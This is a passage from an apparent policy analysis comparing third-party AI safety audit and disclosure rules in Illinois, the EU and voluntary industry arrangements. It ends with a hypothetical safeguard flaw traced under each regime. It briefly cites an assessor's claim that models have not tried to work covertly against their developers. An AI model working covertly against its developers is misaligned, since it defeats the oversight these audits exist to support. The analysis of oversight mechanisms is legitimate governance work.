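| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.002 percent of revenue, while a 3 percent penalty would be $1.5 billion. In Illinois, losing customers after a bad audit would probably hurt such a developer more than the fine. In the EU, customers may never read about the problem, so the regulator's powers matter more. Under the AI Act, the Commission can require a company to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model.

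The EU's arrangement therefore depends on whether the AI Office has the staff to read what it receives and is willing to use its powers. Enforcement starts in 2026 for new models and 2027 for existing ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). If the office does nothing about a finding, outsiders are unlikely to notice, because they cannot see what it was told.

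### Who may act as an auditor

The Illinois Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and to have shown that they are competent, including by employing or hiring people with expertise in frontier AI safety. Accountants have long had such standards, but there are no agreed equivalents yet for testing frontier models. A consulting firm with a few newly hired experts might meet the competence requirement.

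Three other state laws begin to address this, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. California's SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups to write standards and procedures for auditors. Its companion, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to investigate licensing and recommend a law, which legislators could consider in early 2027. The coalition is an advocacy group that testified on the California bills, so it is not neutral about them.

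Registration and licensing mainly address competence and honesty. A state can remove a bad auditor from a register, but the risk of losing a licence did not stop auditors in Gujarat from misreporting. As the coalition describes them, none of the three laws specifies who may read an audit. If a register also recorded which developer each auditor was working for, outsiders could count the audits and look for missing reports.

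### The White House accord

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the federal government that they will hire outside auditors. The accord they signed with the White House in September 2026 contained four commitments but no dates. They have since agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force (Stan, 2026, *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*). By December 31, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting at which an independent committee of its board reviews compliance.

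None of these commitments covers publishing an audit or giving it to the government. Stan also points out that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. If an auditor hired on December 31 took about eleven weeks, as METR did at Anthropic, it would finish in mid-March, so the board committees would hold their first meetings without its findings.

Because the word "auditor" is so broad, a company could meet the deadline either by hiring a firm to advise its managers privately or by accepting an assessor that reports to the public. OpenAI's November agreements with embedded assessors, which it presented as fulfilling the accord, include both kinds of work.

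The accord is also unlikely to replace the audit in Illinois. The Illinois Act lets developers comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, but only if it requires independent audits that are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. The accord is a voluntary pledge to hire an auditor, so it does not require an audit.

### What assessors and developers propose

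The fullest alternative comes from the assessors, in the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed it in September, shortly after several AI companies had called for embedded assessors. The signatories include the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Staff of METR and Transluce also signed, in a personal capacity.

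Under the letter's conditions, an assessor could report a serious flaw to the company's board promptly, without managers filtering the message. It would then publish the finding and the evidence for it. The company would have a limited time to redact material, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. The letter does not name anyone to settle disputes over what counts as critical. Anthropic could argue that its removal of evidence from METR's report met even this standard.

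The letter also includes terms meant to protect the assessor from pressure before publication. No AI company may own or govern the assessor, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on the findings. Companies should not sue in retaliation, and the assessor's funding should continue even if its conclusions are unflattering. These terms go further than the Illinois Act, which does not rule out side business and lets a dissatisfied developer change auditors.

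Another condition addresses shopping among assessors. The letter calls on each company to embed several organisations and encourage them to explain where their conclusions differ. Readers would then see disagreements that a company could otherwise hide by choosing which report to publish.

The letter describes AEF-1, a standard set of terms for evaluations, as a first step toward making such conditions routine, and cites METR's spring pilot as an early use of it. That pilot allowed exits without public notice, so following the standard does not guarantee that outsiders will know when an assessment has begun or why it ended.

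Many signatories would gain work or influence if companies accepted the letter's conditions, so the proposal should be examined carefully, particularly its demand that assessors have access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees. That access would make it harder for a company to steer assessors away from a problem, but it would also give more people material that could leak. The letter would exempt some data belonging to customers and other outsiders from this access.

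OpenAI published its own principles four days after the letter. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test*, reports that developers would have time to fix a finding before publication and could ask for redactions. As with coordinated vulnerability disclosure, this arrangement would pressure developers only if it came with a deadline. Without one, a developer could delay publication indefinitely by not finishing the fix.

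OpenAI's principles also define what assessors would check. A safety claim is a specific statement about a model that can be tested against evidence, and it includes the risks, conditions and assumptions it covers. A safety case combines these claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity, and states what risk remains. OpenAI wants outside assessors to examine whether the evidence supports these arguments and whether its staff followed the conditions in them. It expects different assessors to examine different parts, depending on their expertise.

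Apollo's work at OpenAI shows how specific claims can help to divide a finding, so that the public gets the conclusion and the company gets the evidence. One of its four claims is that models have not tried to work covertly against their developers during internal use. If Apollo found a transcript of a model trying to do this, it could report publicly that the claim was false, even if OpenAI redacted the transcript. A vague assurance that a model is "safe enough" would be much harder to refute in one sentence.

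But a developer that writes the claims can leave out the ones it expects to fail. If Apollo's four claims hold but the real danger falls under a fifth that nobody wrote down, a favourable report could make readers overconfident. Dividing the safety case among several assessors makes this more likely, because each could confirm its own part while nobody examined the gaps between the parts. At least one assessor should therefore be free to decide what to look for, as METR is within the access OpenAI has agreed to.

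Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to label the depth of an assessment, with higher levels giving readers more confidence in the findings. They recommend the lowest level as the baseline for frontier AI generally, and the next as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The highest levels need technical methods that are not ready yet.

A public summary that stated the level would show readers how thorough the assessor had been without revealing evidence. "No serious problem found" deserves less trust after a review of company documents than after months of access to staff and internal systems. METR's ten-day evaluation of Mythos 5.1 and its eleven weeks at Anthropic differed in this way, but readers had to work that out from the text. Brundage and colleagues themselves warn that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise. Labels make this easier, because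 a developer may do only what a level requires, much as factories do when preparing for a certificate.

### One finding under three sets of rules

To compare the rules, suppose that on March 1, 2028 an outside assessor discovers that a novice can defeat a released model's safeguard against biological weapons within an hour and get expert-level help. The company's framework forbids offering a model with this weakness. Nobody has used the flaw to cause harm.

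In the first case, the assessor is the company's auditor under the Illinois Act. In the second, it is an outside evaluator under the EU code. In the third, it works under a voluntary contract like Transluce's. Under that contract, the assessor has six weeks to do the work, the company can request redactions, and a committee that oversees the company receives the full findings. The table assumes that the Illinois auditor delivers its report on May 1 and that the voluntary assessor publishes in mid-May, after the company has had a month to respond.

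| | After a week | After three months | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | The auditor and the staff it deals with | Also state officials and the public, from the redacted report | The same people, and a second auditor may be checking |
| EU code | The evaluator and the company | Probably the AI Office, in full; perhaps the public, in general terms | The AI Office; perhaps the public, in general terms |
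| Voluntary contract | The assessor and its contact at the company | Also the oversight committee, in full, and the public, from a redacted report | The same people |

During the first week, none of the three arrangements requires anyone to tell a regulator. The flaw is not a critical safety incident under Illinois law, because an assessor found it in a test and it has hurt nobody. A covered employee who considered it a serious danger could legally report it to the state, and this might be the quickest way for an official to learn of it.

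After three months, the Illinois public knows more than the European public if the auditor works quickly. The Act requires a yearly audit but sets no deadline for finishing it. If the audit took six months, state officials and the public would learn nothing from it until the autumn. If a flaw appeared just after one audit ended, the next might not begin for a year. With two months for the work and another for publication, the finding would become public after about fifteen months. By then, the company might have released four newer models at the pace Gomez and colleagues estimated.

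The published report might also contain very little, because the company could argue that describing the weakness would endanger public safety, which the Act accepts as a ground for redaction. That would be a sound reason to redact the wording that defeats the safeguard, but a weaker reason to redact the fact that the safeguard failed. Readers should at least learn that the company departed from its framework and that it removed something for safety reasons.

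In Europe, the finding undermines the company's argument that the model's risks are acceptable, so the company must update its Model Report within a "reasonable" time. It then has five business days after approving the update to give the AI Office access. Samwald and colleagues do not define "reasonable", and a company could spend weeks deciding whether the finding was serious enough. But once the update arrives, the office can read the evidence and ask for the test transcripts, while officials in Illinois still have only the redacted report.

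After three months, the voluntary contract looks as good as the Illinois Act, and its oversight committee knows more than anyone in the Illinois government. But this result depends on the contract's terms. Under Transluce's terms, the finding would never appear in the public report if the company used the model only internally. Under the approval clause in OpenAI's 2025 excerpts, the company could stop the assessor from publishing at all. With such a contract, a regulator would generally learn no more than the public unless another law required the company to report.

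A year later, it matters most whether the company has repaired the safeguard. The Illinois auditor's recommendations do not bind the company, and the Act does not require the next auditor to follow them up. But if the company still offers the model without repairing the safeguard, it is still breaking its own framework, so the next audit should report the same deviation and the attorney general could seek a penalty. Under the EU code, the company must review each year whether it has kept to its framework, record any breaches and plan how to correct them. Transluce's contract covers a single six-week project, so nobody from outside may return to check unless the company invites them.

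The result also depends on the type of flaw. If the safeguard had been meant to stop people from using the model in cyberattacks, the Illinois Act might not have covered the finding, because it counts cyberattacks as a catastrophic risk only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The EU code covers offensive cyber capabilities more broadly.

If someone used the flaw in April and one person died, the company would have to report its model's suspected role to the AI Office within ten days of learning of it. The office would then know about the weakness even if the company had not finished updating its Model Report. A single death might not trigger Illinois's 72-hour rule, because the Act's definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. State officials could still be waiting for the auditor's report.
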